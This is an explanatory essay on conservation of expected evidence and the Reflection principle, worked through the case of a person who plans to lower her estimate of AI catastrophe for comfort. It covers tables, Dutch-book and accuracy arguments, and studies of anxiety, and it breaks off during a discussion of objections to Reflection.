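# Conservation of expected evidence and the plan to lower one's estimate of AI catastrophe for comfort

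## Wanting a lower estimate of AI catastrophe

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem in probability theory. It says that a person's current degree of belief must equal the degree of belief they expect, on average, to hold after learning more. The theorem applies to any belief, including the belief that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill everyone. Some people who take that possibility seriously find it hard to live with and hope to believe in it less a year from now. The theorem bears on whether they can reasonably plan to lower their estimate.

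### What the number refers to

A catastrophe estimate, or p(doom), is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or permanent loss of human control, either by a stated date or ever. Others use the term more loosely. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, also includes an irreversible collapse of civilization. Axios (2026), in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, uses "doom" as a catch-all that includes both people using AI to build weapons and systems escaping control.

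The best-known estimates are also hard to compare because few specify a time period. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". Both posts appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The other estimates Axios collected don't specify a time period: 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, as much as 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly".

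Even a 20% estimate with a stated time frame may refer to a disaster that would leave most of humanity alive, rather than to extinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts, who gave about a one in five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions.

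In an estimate of AI catastrophe, the time frame matters as much as the event. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) asks separately whether extinction could come in the near term and whether it is inevitable in the long run, and a person can sensibly answer yes to either question and no to the other. Pollsters often ask only about the long run. In a POLITICO poll of 2,064 American adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will "someday" destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That 63% would include both someone who thinks the danger is two centuries away and someone who expects to die of it before 2030.

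A catastrophe by the end of 2036 is also a catastrophe at some time, so nobody can coherently give "by the end of 2036" a higher probability than "ever". Suppose someone puts 20% on catastrophe by the end of 2036 and 35% on catastrophe ever, which leaves 15% for a later one. If 2037 begins without a catastrophe and they have learned nothing else, their estimate for "by the end of 2036" drops to zero. Their estimate for "ever" drops to about 19%, which is the 15% divided by the 80% chance they had given to reaching 2037 without a catastrophe.

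Phrases such as "within the next decade" also make estimates hard to compare, because the period they cover shifts over time. When Hubinger's post went up, the next decade ended in September 2036. A year later, the same words would cover a period ending in September 2037. Anyone who wants to know whether their estimate has fallen has to compare two beliefs about the same proposition, with a fixed end date.

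### Distress among people with high estimates

For the couple in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, the probability of AI catastrophe affects how long they expect their infant daughter to live. One parent writes, "I don't know that she even gets an adolescence." In an earlier letter to the girl, her mother said she hoped to give her a good childhood, but she did not promise a good world.

Coxon's account comes from inside the laboratories. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". According to SmarterArticles, Coxon later told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. Coxon was trying to raise an alarm and had reason to pick vivid details, but the fear has also reached people with no connection to the laboratories. Candice Thompson, a therapist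 in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that clients now regularly bring up fears about AI, even those outside the technology industry. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes Thompson as having "never seen an existential threat like this" as a therapist.

A number may have this effect partly because of how people hear it. Axios points out that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review for psychiatrists, gives a more clinical explanation. Jo sorts AI anxiety into five kinds, one of which is existential and catastrophic anxiety about the future, and connects that kind with threats that are large, hard to predict and outside the sufferer's influence. Imagined scenarios,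 media stories and warnings from prominent experts can strengthen it. AI anxiety is not an established diagnosis, and Jo considers the evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms limited. In one study Jo cites, of 217 Romanian adults, stress from AI technology accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety, but the researchers measured participants only once and used a general measure of technology stress.

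Surveys find worry on a much larger scale, though most of them ask about something milder than distress. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that in June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In the American Psychological Association's 2025 survey, 57% reported stress related to AI, according to HeartMath's *Summary* of the results. Many of them may be worried about their jobs, so the 57% doesn't measure how many people lose sleep over an estimate of catastrophe.

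A person's temperament may also influence their estimate. Hedrih summarises a study in which Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 US residents and found that the more neurotic and lonelier participants viewed AI's large-scale impact more negatively. The data are from June 2023, before much of what now frightens people about AI had happened, and a correlation doesn't show which came first. Still, a frightened person has some reason to wonder how much their fear has raised their estimate.

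### Credence and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Credences obey the rules of probability, so a person's credences in a proposition and in its denial add up to 1. A credence depends on the believer's information, so two people can have different credences about the same event without either making an arithmetic mistake.

A driver's car will not start. From experience with this car, the driver thinks it 40% likely that the battery is flat and 60% likely that something else is wrong. The 40% is the driver's prior, the credence they hold before seeing a given piece of evidence. Here the evidence is whether the dashboard lights come on. The driver thinks the lights have a 90% chance of staying dark if the battery is flat. If something else is wrong, they have only a 15% chance of staying dark, perhaps because of a blown fuse.

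The driver turns the key and the lights stay dark. Dark lights are six times as probable with a flat battery as without one (90% against 15%). Six is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The quickest way to use it is with odds. The driver's initial credence of 40% in a flat battery corresponds to odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying by six gives 12 to 3, or 4 to 1, which is a credence of 80%. This credence after the evidence is called the posterior. If the lights had come on, the same method would have lowered the driver's credence to about 7%.

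The driver could have worked out both results before touching the key. At that stage, 80% was a conditional credence, the driver's credence in a flat battery *given* dark lights. When someone who conditionalizes learns some evidence, they adopt the credence they previously had in the hypothesis given that evidence. A driver who conditionalizes therefore moves to 80% on seeing dark lights.

### A plan to reach 5%

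Suppose that in December 2026 Ruth estimates a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2036. She sleeps badly, has stopped making plans more than a few years ahead, and has decided that she can't go on like this. She tells a friend that her estimate will be 5% by December 2027. She has no particular discovery in mind, and picked 5% because she thinks she could live with it. Planned reassurance is an intention like hers to hold a lower estimate of catastrophe later because it would feel better.

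Ruth wants a large drop in her odds of catastrophe, from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 19. To get there by conditionalizing, she would need evidence that is nearly five times as probable if no catastrophe is coming by 2036 as it is if one is coming. The driver got stronger evidence than that from the dashboard, but it is harder to say what news about AI in a single year would give Ruth evidence that strong.

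Her announcement, "I plan to lower my estimate," is also ambiguous. She might expect good news, or she might intend to read optimists, correct an error, simply decide to believe something else, or think about the subject less. Whether her plan is reasonable depends on which of these she means.

Perhaps Ruth expects events to lower her estimate, such as governments agreeing on limits, researchers making progress on alignment, or AI advancing more slowly than she feared. Similarly, *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposes that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today", meaning June 2025, and Valentine guesses that it will. The proposal specifies the reassuring evidence in advance, though vaguely, and so allows for the possibility that it won't appear. By September 2026, Axios was reporting that AI's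 autonomy, hacking ability and capacity to speed up AI research had all leapt dramatically within a single year, so Valentine's condition looks hard to meet. If Ruth is relying on good news and 2027 goes badly, her estimate will still be 20% or higher in December.

Ruth has more control over the result if her plan is about what she reads. She could mute Coxon and Hubinger and spend the year on essays such as *You will be OK*, in which a middle-aged professor with a position at an AI company urges young readers to put their energy into "thinking positive and preparing for the weird". The professor admits deep uncertainty about the predictions and tells readers that they should disagree with them, but a reader looking for comfort might skip that part. Under this plan, the news in 2027 could be bad and Ruth might hear little of it.

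Ruth's 20% may have been wrong from the start. She may have copied it from a headline about Musk, arrived at it during a bad week, or absorbed it from the people around her. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose among American liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 but barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so something else seems to be shaping how worried people are. Deliberately revising an estimate to make it more accurate is recalibration, and it doesn't require any news. People can hold these numbers loosely, though. The writer of *My AI vibes are shifting*, less worried than a couple of years earlier, describes a drop from "perhaps" 5% to "like 1%" and calls the figures a matter of vibes. The post lists considerations that point in both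 directions, and a commenter reasonably asks why they add up to a fall of that size, a question Ruth could also face about her 5%.

Ruth may instead mean that she will resolve to believe the probability is 5%, as someone might resolve to be punctual, even though she has found no mistake and expects no news. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* treats what to believe, what to do, where to put one's attention and what to feel as separate questions. Ruth would be using an answer about what to feel to decide what to believe.

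If Ruth wants only to think about the subject less, the 5% may be just a figure of speech. If asked in December 2027, she would still say 20%, but she would have gone weeks without thinking about the question. Many people already seem to live this way. In October 2025, according to SmarterArticles, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. *Another Way to Be Okay* is one of many pieces of advice for people who want to be calmer without changing their estimates.

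In practice these plans overlap. Suppose Ruth mutes the pessimists in January because she wants to sleep. If the optimists stay in her feed, then six months later she has spent half a year reading them, even though she never meant to change her mind.

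## Why the average expected revision is zero

Even if Ruth mutes nobody, waits for news and responds to it honestly, she can't expect the news to lower her estimate on average.

### One report, two possible verdicts

In the spring of 2027, a group of independent researchers will publish a safety report on the leading AI systems. To keep the example simple, their verdict will be either reassuring or alarming. If a catastrophe is coming by the end of 2036, Ruth still sees a 40% chance of a reassuring report, because the researchers might miss the problem or it might not exist yet. If no catastrophe is coming, she puts the chance at 70%.

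If the next decade could go in 1,000 equally likely ways, Ruth's estimate of 20% means that 200 of them contain a catastrophe.

| | Catastrophe by end of 2036 | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring report | 80 | 560 | 640 |
| Alarming report | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If the report is reassuring, Ruth is in one of 640 futures, of which 80 contain a catastrophe, so her estimate falls to 12.5%. If it is alarming, she is in one of 360 futures, of which 120 contain a catastrophe, so her estimate rises to 33.3%. Before the report comes out, she gives her estimate a 64% chance of falling to 12.5% and a 36% chance of rising to 33.3%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.64 × 12.5% + 0.36 × 33.3%, or 8% + 12%, which is the 20% she started with.

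The 8% and the 12% correspond to the 80 and 120 catastrophic futures in the table. The report divides these 200 futures into two groups without removing any, so averaging over the two verdicts counts all 200 and gives the original 20%.

The general proof is just as short. Let H be any hypothesis and E any piece of evidence. Either E turns out true or it doesn't, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E).

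P(H|E) means the credence in H given E. By definition, P(H and E) equals P(H|E) × P(E), and the same goes for not-E. Substituting gives

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E).

The left side is the prior, and the right side is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of ending up with it. Subtracting the prior from both sides gives an expected change of zero. For Ruth, a 64% chance that her estimate falls by 7.5 percentage points offsets a 36% chance that it rises by 13.3, since each product is 4.8 points.

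Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, named the theorem in the 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The theorem itself is much older, and probability textbooks call it the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. If a woman in prison was afraid, they took her fear as proof of guilt. If she wasn't afraid, they took that as proof too, saying that witches put on a bold front. The theorem rules this out, because if fear makes guilt more probable, its absence must make guilt less probable.

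If an alarming report would raise Ruth's estimate, a reassuring one has to lower it, even if only slightly. She would be reasoning like Spee's accusers if she treated the alarming report as bad news and the reassuring one as a sign that the laboratories are hiding something. An anxious reader of AI news can easily make this mistake. Under the same rule, someone determined to be comforted can't count both reports as good news.

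### More verdicts and more reports

Real evidence rarely comes in only two forms. Suppose the researchers could also reach a mixed verdict. If a catastrophe is coming, Ruth gives the reassuring, mixed and alarming verdicts probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. If none is coming, she gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Her estimate would then go to 9.1% with probability 44%, stay at 20% with probability 30%, or go to 38.5% with probability 26%. These again average 20%. For any list of outcomes E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which will occur,

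P(H) = P(H|E₁)P(E₁) + P(H|E₂)P(E₂) + …

In the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, Liang (2022) proves the same result for any kind of evidence, including measurements on a continuous scale. Liang also explains it by asking someone who expects more information to change their mind, "why haven't you done so already?"

The theorem also applies to a series of observations. Suppose the researchers publish a second report in the autumn, as reliable as the first and with unrelated errors. If the first report was reassuring, Ruth begins the autumn at 12.5%. She then has a 66% chance of moving to 7.5% after another reassuring report and a 34% chance of moving to 22.2% after an alarming one, for an average of 12.5%. If the first report was alarming, the second takes her from 33.3% to either 22.2% or 50%, and the average is 33.3%. Looking ahead from December 2026, she has a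 42.4% chance of ending at 7.5%, a 43.2% chance of ending at 22.2% and a 14.4% chance of ending at 50%. The average is still 20%.

The successive credences of someone who conditionalizes form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. The same pattern appears in medicine. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) explains that once a doctor has updated a patient's estimated risk of disease after a test, the estimate has no systematic tendency to drift further in the same direction. Similarly, a reassuring report in spring gives Ruth no reason to expect her estimate to fall further in autumn. She has already taken that report into account, so the expected value of her next estimate is 12.5%, the same as her current one.

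Conservation of expected evidence requires only that the average revision be zero. *Martingale Score* (2025), which uses this property to test whether language models reason rationally, correctly defines it as an expected change of zero but also takes it to rule out using the prior to predict the direction of a change. That is too strong, since Ruth can correctly predict that the first report will probably lower her estimate.

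Ruth also calculates this average using her own probabilities, and a friend who is certain that no catastrophe is coming would get a different one. The friend gives a reassuring report a 70% chance, while Ruth gives it 64%, so the friend expects Ruth's estimate to average 18.75% after the first report. Someone certain that a catastrophe is coming would expect it to average 25%. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) gives the general rule that, if the true hypothesis is held fixed, a Bayesian's credence in it rises on average as the data come in. The friend can therefore sincerely tell Ruth to keep reading because she will feel better about the odds. Ruth can't adopt this expectation without also accepting the friend's reasons for thinking that no catastrophe is coming. If she weights the two averages by her own credences, 80% for no catastrophe and 20% for catastrophe, she gets her original estimate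 of 20%.

### How likely a large fall can be

The fixed average limits how confident anyone can be that their estimate will change a lot. Suppose Ruth thinks she has a chance q of ending 2027 with an estimate of 40% or more. Even if her estimate would otherwise fall to zero, her average future estimate is at least q × 40%. That average must equal her current 20%, so q can't exceed one half. In general, someone whose current estimate is p can give at most a p/t chance to ending at t or higher. Nobody should think their estimate is more than 50% likely to double, or more than 10% likely to grow tenfold.

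The same limit applies to the chance of *ever* reaching t. Ruth's estimate might touch 40% in June and drop back by December. Suppose she instead freezes her estimate the first time it reaches 40% and ignores all later evidence. Freezing it doesn't change the average, because at that moment her expected later estimate equals the frozen one. Her final estimates still average 20%, so the chance that she ever freezes it is at most half. *L2 martingales* contains the formal versions of both steps, an optional stopping theorem and Ville's inequality.

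Ruth also can't lower her average estimate by optional stopping, such as reading the autumn report only if the spring one alarms her. With that rule, she would end at 12.5% with probability 64%, at 22.2% with probability 21.6%, and at 50% with probability 14.4%. The average is 20%, the same as if she always read both.

The same rule, applied to Ruth's credence that there will be no catastrophe, limits the chance that her estimate of catastrophe will fall to a given level. Her credence in no catastrophe starts at 80% and must reach at least 95% for her estimate of catastrophe to fall to 5% or lower. The chance of this ever happening is at most 80/95, or about 84%. In general, the chance that a credence of p ever falls to t or lower is at most (1 − p)/(1 − t).

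If Ruth's estimate starts at 20%, it could have up to an 89% chance of halving at some point, but at most a 50% chance of doubling. It has only 20 points to fall and 80 to rise, so a small chance of a very large rise can balance a large chance of a modest fall.

Some possible evidence would give Ruth an 84% chance of reaching 5%. Liang proves that any set of posteriors whose probability-weighted average equals the prior could come from some piece of evidence, and the proof shows how to construct it. In Ruth's case, the report would always have to be reassuring if no catastrophe was coming, and reassuring only 21% of the time if one was. A reassuring report would take her to 5%. An alarming one, with a probability of about 16%, would make her certain of catastrophe.

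No report in 2027 is likely to be that good. If Ruth can't think of anything she might learn that year that would raise her estimate above 40%, her chance of ending the year at 5% or lower is at most 57%. With reports like those in the example, two reassuring ones in a row would lower her estimate to 7.5% and three would lower it to about 4.5%, so she would need three. She should give that a probability of only 29%.

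Over the whole decade, the 84% is unremarkable, because Ruth already thinks it 80% likely that 2036 will end without a catastrophe, in which case her estimate for that period will drop to zero. The chance that her estimate will fall to 5% at some point is therefore between 80% and 84%. Her plan is ambitious because of its December 2027 deadline.

The calculation can also start from a person's confidence about their future estimate and give the highest estimate they can hold now. If someone is 95% sure that their estimate will end at 5% or lower, those futures contribute at most 0.95 × 5%, or 4.75%, to their current estimate. The remaining 5% of futures contribute at most 5%, which happens if the person becomes certain of catastrophe in all of them. Their current estimate can therefore be at most 9.75%.

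### When learning more can bring relief

Ruth wants to sleep better, and an honest inquiry might help even though she can't expect it to lower her estimate on average. Whether it helps depends on how her distress varies with her estimate.

Suppose Ruth's distress is proportional to her estimate, at one unit per percentage point. She has 20 units now. After the spring report she will have either 12.5 or 33.3, and the probability-weighted average is still 20, so on average reading the report will make her feel neither better nor worse. *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (2019) makes the same point about pleasant and unpleasant anticipation. When the feeling is proportional to the expected value of what lies ahead, its expected level is the same however the information arrives.

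Many people's distress probably isn't proportional to their estimate. Perhaps Ruth sleeps equally badly at any estimate above 15% and well at any lower one. Her estimate is now 20%, so she sleeps badly. Reading the report gives her a 64% chance of relief, and an alarming verdict can't make her nights any worse. She therefore has a good reason to read it, even if she expects no average change in her estimate and reads it impartially.

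Whether the report can help someone sleep depends on where their threshold is. If Ruth could sleep only at 5% or lower, it couldn't help her, because even a reassuring verdict would leave her at 12.5%. Nor could it help someone with a 15% threshold who starts at 12%, because they are already below it. An alarming report would raise that person's estimate to about 21%, and they should assign a 34% probability to getting one.

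How much distress Ruth feels above the threshold also matters. Suppose she feels none up to 15% and one unit for each point beyond it. At 20% she has five units. She will probably feel better after reading the report, since it still gives her a 64% chance of complete relief. But it also gives her a 36% chance of 18.3 units, so her expected distress rises from five units to 6.6.

Whether reading the report raises or lowers expected distress depends on how distress changes with the estimate. Suppose a graph plots distress against the estimate, and a straight line joins the points on the curve at 12.5% and 33.3%. At 20%, the height of the line is expected distress after the report, and the height of the curve is present distress. If each extra percentage point adds more distress than the last, the curve bends upwards and the line lies above it, so the report raises expected distress. For example,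 if distress grows with the square of the estimate, the increase is a quarter. The report lowers expected distress if the curve levels off, because the line then lies below it.

Economists use this rule to explain why patients put off medical tests that would help them. *Information Greenhouse* (Chen, 2024) states the rule in terms of hope and models a patient who suspects a serious illness and cares about how the waiting feels as well as about recovering. If each addition to hope brings less comfort than the one before, bad news takes away more comfort than equally likely good news of the same size adds. The patient can then expect the test to reduce their comfort on average, which gives them a reason to avoid it. Chen cites evidence linking such avoidance to delayed mammograms. The test may still be worth having, because its result can guide treatment. Similarly, Ruth might read a report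 that she expects to upset her if it would help her decide what to do with the next ten years.

The doctor in Chen's model can also comfort the patient by sometimes making an unfavourable prognosis look favourable, and never the reverse. Because the patient knows this policy, they give a favourable message less weight than they otherwise would, and an unfavourable one leaves them in no doubt. The doctor can change how widely the patient's possible later beliefs spread around their present one, which may be enough to make the test bearable, but can't change the average of those later beliefs.

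Uncertainty itself is sometimes stressful. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) had 45 people play a guessing game with painful electric shocks. On each of 320 trials, participants saw one of two rocks and guessed whether a snake was underneath. Whenever there was a snake, they got a shock on the hand. The probabilities changed every 26 to 38 trials, so participants had to keep relearning them. The researchers estimated each person's changing beliefs from their guesses and compared them with their reported stress. The best predictor of stress they tried was p(1 − p), where p is the probability the person currently assigned to a shock. It is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest when p is 50%. Pupil size and sweating also tracked it.

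If Ruth's distress worked like that, she could expect learning to reduce it. At 20%, p(1 − p) is 0.16. It would fall to 0.109 after a reassuring report and rise to 0.222 after an alarming one, so its expected value after the report is 0.15. The expected reduction is only about 6%, but any informative report would produce one. Augenblick and Rabin, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that a Bayesian's expected belief movement equals their expected reduction in uncertainty. If movement is measured as the squared change in credence and uncertainty as p(1 − p), the expected movement and the expected reduction are both 0.01 for Ruth's report.

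The shock experiment is a weak guide to fear of AI, though, because its participants faced brief pain and learned the outcome of each trial almost at once. Taken literally, the curve also implies that someone certain of human extinction would be as calm as someone certain of survival. The curve fits Ruth better if her distress comes from not knowing whether to plan for the 2040s than if it comes from the thought of the catastrophe itself.

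### What the theorem assumes

The equation P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E) relates credences that Ruth holds today, and it is true of anyone whose credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Real people's credences are often incoherent. Ruth might say 20% overall, 12.5% after a reassuring report and 25% after an alarming one, and still give the reassuring report a 64% chance. Her estimates after the two reports would then average 17% instead of 20%, so at least one of her figures has to change, but the theorem doesn't determine which. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* similarly warns that the martingale property is an idealization, because the risks doctors estimate only approximate the exact conditional probabilities.

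Moving from today's conditional credences to what Ruth will believe in December 2027 requires further assumptions. Briggs sets out most of them in *Distorted Reflection* (2009), which defends a restricted form of the Reflection principle, the rule that a person's present credence should match their expected future credence. Another assumption is that the proposition, catastrophe by the end of 2036, stays fixed.

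She also has to know her current conditional credences and be certain she will conditionalize. If she suspects she will talk herself down to 5% whatever the report contains, her expected future credence need not be 20%.

The possible pieces of evidence must cover every case without overlapping. If the researchers might never publish, "no report" is a third outcome and needs its own probability and posterior. Ruth must also be sure that she will recognise which outcome has occurred, and won't mistake an alarming report for a reassuring one or believe a forged one.

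Finally, she can't expect to forget what she knows. Briggs borrows an example from the philosopher William Talbott, in which someone eating spaghetti expects to forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. They can predict that their credence in having eaten spaghetti that evening will fall to 10%, but this gives them no reason to doubt that they are eating it now. Few people can be completely sure of their future memory and judgment. But according to Briggs, the present credence of someone who is nearly certain of conditionalizing on true evidence should be close to their expected future credence.

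## Why planning to be reassured conflicts with the present estimate

When Ruth announces that her estimate will be 5% by December 2027, her friend could ask whether 5% will be a better estimate than 20%. If Ruth says yes, she has to explain why her estimate is still 20%. If she says no, she has to explain why she plans to hold an estimate she considers too low.

This is the main argument against planned reassurance, and it has five premises:

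1. Ruth's credence in a catastrophe by the end of 2036 is now 20%.
2. She expects her credence in December 2027 to be lower.
3. Either she regards that later credence as better informed than her present one, or she doesn't.
4. If she does, she should move towards it now.
5. If she doesn't, she is planning to be wrong by her own present lights.

If the premises are true, Ruth can't keep her estimate at 20% while planning to lower it to 5% and defending 5% as more accurate. Every premise except the first is open to challenge.

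In the second premise, "expects" has to refer to an average, because people often plan things they may not manage. If Ruth gives her plan an even chance of success and would otherwise stay at 20%, her expected credence is 12.5%, and the argument applies to the fall from 20% to 12.5%. But if she thinks a fall is likely and a large rise is less likely, and the average is still 20%, her expectation doesn't conflict with her present estimate.

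The third premise seems to leave out people who partly trust their later estimate. Ruth may expect her estimate to fall partly because of what she learns in 2027 and partly because of wishful thinking. If she believes that a fair reading of the year's evidence would leave her at 15% on average, then her estimate should be 15% today. By her own account, the evidence won't justify the other ten points of the fall.

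As for the fourth premise, Ruth will certainly be better informed in December 2027, because she will have seen another year of AI. That alone gives her no reason to change her estimate, since she doesn't know what she will have learned. She has a reason only if she also knows roughly what estimate a fair reading of the new evidence will support.

Some philosophers would object that expecting evidence isn't the same as having it. Briggs discusses an example from Luc Bovens, in which a scientist at a small-town university seems to have strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt such discoveries within three months, and with good reason. The scientist might want to stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs thinks the scientist shouldn't wait, as long as the scientist expects that evidence to be true and not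 misleading. The same would apply to Ruth if most people who start with a 20% estimate of AI catastrophe fell to 5% after a year of careful, impartial study, because their record would itself be evidence she could use today.

The word "wrong" is imprecise in the fifth premise. Ruth thinks there is an 80% chance that 2036 will end without a catastrophe, in which case 5% will have been closer to the truth than 20%. She needs some other sense in which she expects 5% to be wrong. Philosophers have looked for one in betting and in accuracy.

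### The Reflection principle and a sure loss

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the Reflection principle in the 1984 paper *Belief and the Will*. In symbols,

P(H | my credence in H at a later time will be x) = x.

According to this principle, if Ruth supposes that her credence in a catastrophe will be 5% in December 2027, her credence under that supposition should also be 5%. If she is certain that it will be 5%, it should be 5% today. If she is unsure what it will be, her present credence should be the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) notes that the statistician Michael Goldstein had already published essentially the same argument for an equivalent principle.

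Van Fraassen originally defended Reflection with an argument about bets. Suppose Ruth can buy a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2036. Her estimate is 20%, so she considers $20 a fair price and buys one. In December 2027 her estimate is 5%, so she considers $5 fair and sells the ticket back. She has lost $15 whether or not a catastrophe is coming, and she could have predicted the loss before she bought the ticket.

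A bookmaker can still guarantee a loss if Ruth is unsure that her plan will work. Suppose she gives it a 60% chance and thinks its success would be no evidence about AI. The bookmaker sells her the $20 ticket but agrees to cancel the sale if she doesn't reach 5%. They also make a side bet in which Ruth wins $6 if she reaches 5% and pays $9 if she doesn't, which is fair at 60%. If she reaches 5%, she loses $15 on the ticket and wins $6 on the side bet, for a net loss of $9. If she doesn't, the sale is cancelled and she loses $9 on the side bet. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together lose her money whatever happens.

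Ruth might reply that she would see the loss coming and refuse to trade. But if she refuses to sell at $5 in 2027, either she doesn't consider $5 fair, so her estimate isn't 5%, or she has a reason other than the price. Christensen (1996) reports a related complaint, that no clever bookmaker knows people's credences and can force them to bet. That is true, but the argument doesn't need a real bookmaker. The bets show a conflict between what Ruth thinks a ticket is worth and what she expects to think it is worth, when she expects to learn nothing that would explain the difference.

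In 1991, David Christensen had raised a deeper objection, arguing that a person's earlier and later beliefs can disagree without any fault, just as two people's beliefs can. If Ruth is at 20% and her neighbour is at 5%, a trader could sell Ruth a ticket for $20, buy one from the neighbour for $5 and keep $15, but nobody would conclude that either of them was irrational. Skyrms (1993) answers that coherence over time is a property of a whole strategy for changing one's mind, and that sceptics go wrong by looking only at a pair of credences. Briggs adds that people have to make inferences and plans over time, so their beliefs at different times should cohere better than two strangers' beliefs do. This seems right for Ruth, who has to decide in 2026 about savings and work that will still matter to her in 2027, whereas her neighbour has no comparable stake in agreeing with her.

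Bets on extinction also have a practical problem. If everyone dies, nobody can collect the $100, so the ticket is worth nothing to Ruth whatever her credence. People might survive a permanent loss of human control, but there might be no court to enforce the debt. Ruth's $15 loss would come in 2027, long before anyone had to settle the ticket, but she would pay $20 for it only if she believed it could pay out. A ticket that pays if there is *no* catastrophe would work better, because the seller could pay in January 2037. But Ruth would be giving up money she could spend in what may be her last ten years, so the price she accepted would depend on how much she preferred to spend early as well as on her credence.

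By 1995, van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on betting arguments, because they depend on what may be an oversimplified theory of decision. He instead used the example of a weather forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates the forecast overnight. Someone reads the forecaster's manual and finds that any possible overnight data would bring the chance of rain below 20% by morning. Listeners deciding that evening whether to plan on an umbrella would then have good reason to distrust the 50%, and a conscientious forecaster would revise the procedure. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may later hold. For precise credences and the averages calculated from them, this requirement gives the 1984 principle.

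If Ruth is certain her estimate will fall to 5%, she resembles the forecaster, because her estimate is below 20% in every future she foresees. Unlike Ruth, the forecaster didn't know about the flaw.

### Accuracy without bets

The argument also works if we measure accuracy instead of money. One common measure is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. Ruth can use her present credences to calculate the error she expects from each estimate.

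| | Ruth's credence | Squared error at 20% | Squared error at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by end of 2036 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.9025 |
| No catastrophe | 80% | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Expected error | | 0.16 | 0.1825 |

Ruth expects that moving to 5% would make her less accurate on average, even though it would probably bring her closer to the truth. The move would increase her error by 0.2625 if a catastrophe comes and reduce it by 0.0375 if none comes. The increase is seven times the reduction, but she considers survival only four times as likely as catastrophe.

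Someone with a credence of p expects a fixed estimate of x to have a squared error of p(1 − p) + (x − p)², which is smallest when x equals p. Ruth's planned move from 20% to 5% therefore adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to her expected error. She would expect 5% to be more accurate than 20% only if her credence were below the midpoint, 12.5%, so she can't sincerely call 5% the better estimate while her credence is still 20%.

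Learning, by contrast, reduces expected error on average. A person with credence p expects a squared error of p(1 − p), and Ruth can expect the spring safety report to reduce hers from 0.16 to 0.15. Whether the report raises or lowers her estimate, the change will be based on evidence about the risk.

This argument depends on how one measures error. If error were simply the distance from the truth, Ruth would expect an error of 0.32 at 20% and 0.23 at 5%, and her expected error would be lowest at zero. But by that measure, anyone whose credence is below 50% would expect to do best by dropping it to zero, even if the credence is that a fair die will land on six. Defenders of the accuracy argument therefore use measures, such as squared error, under which a person expects their own credence to do best. A critic could reasonably say that this choice builds in part of the conclusion. Still, Ruth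 would gain little by using plain distance instead, since it favours zero over both 20% and 5%.

### Drugs, Sirens and forgotten dinners

Reflection as van Fraassen first stated it seems too strong. In an example from Christensen's 1991 paper, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain that they will take LSQ tomorrow can predict this confidence. Under Reflection, they should already be 99% confident that they can fly, which is absurd.

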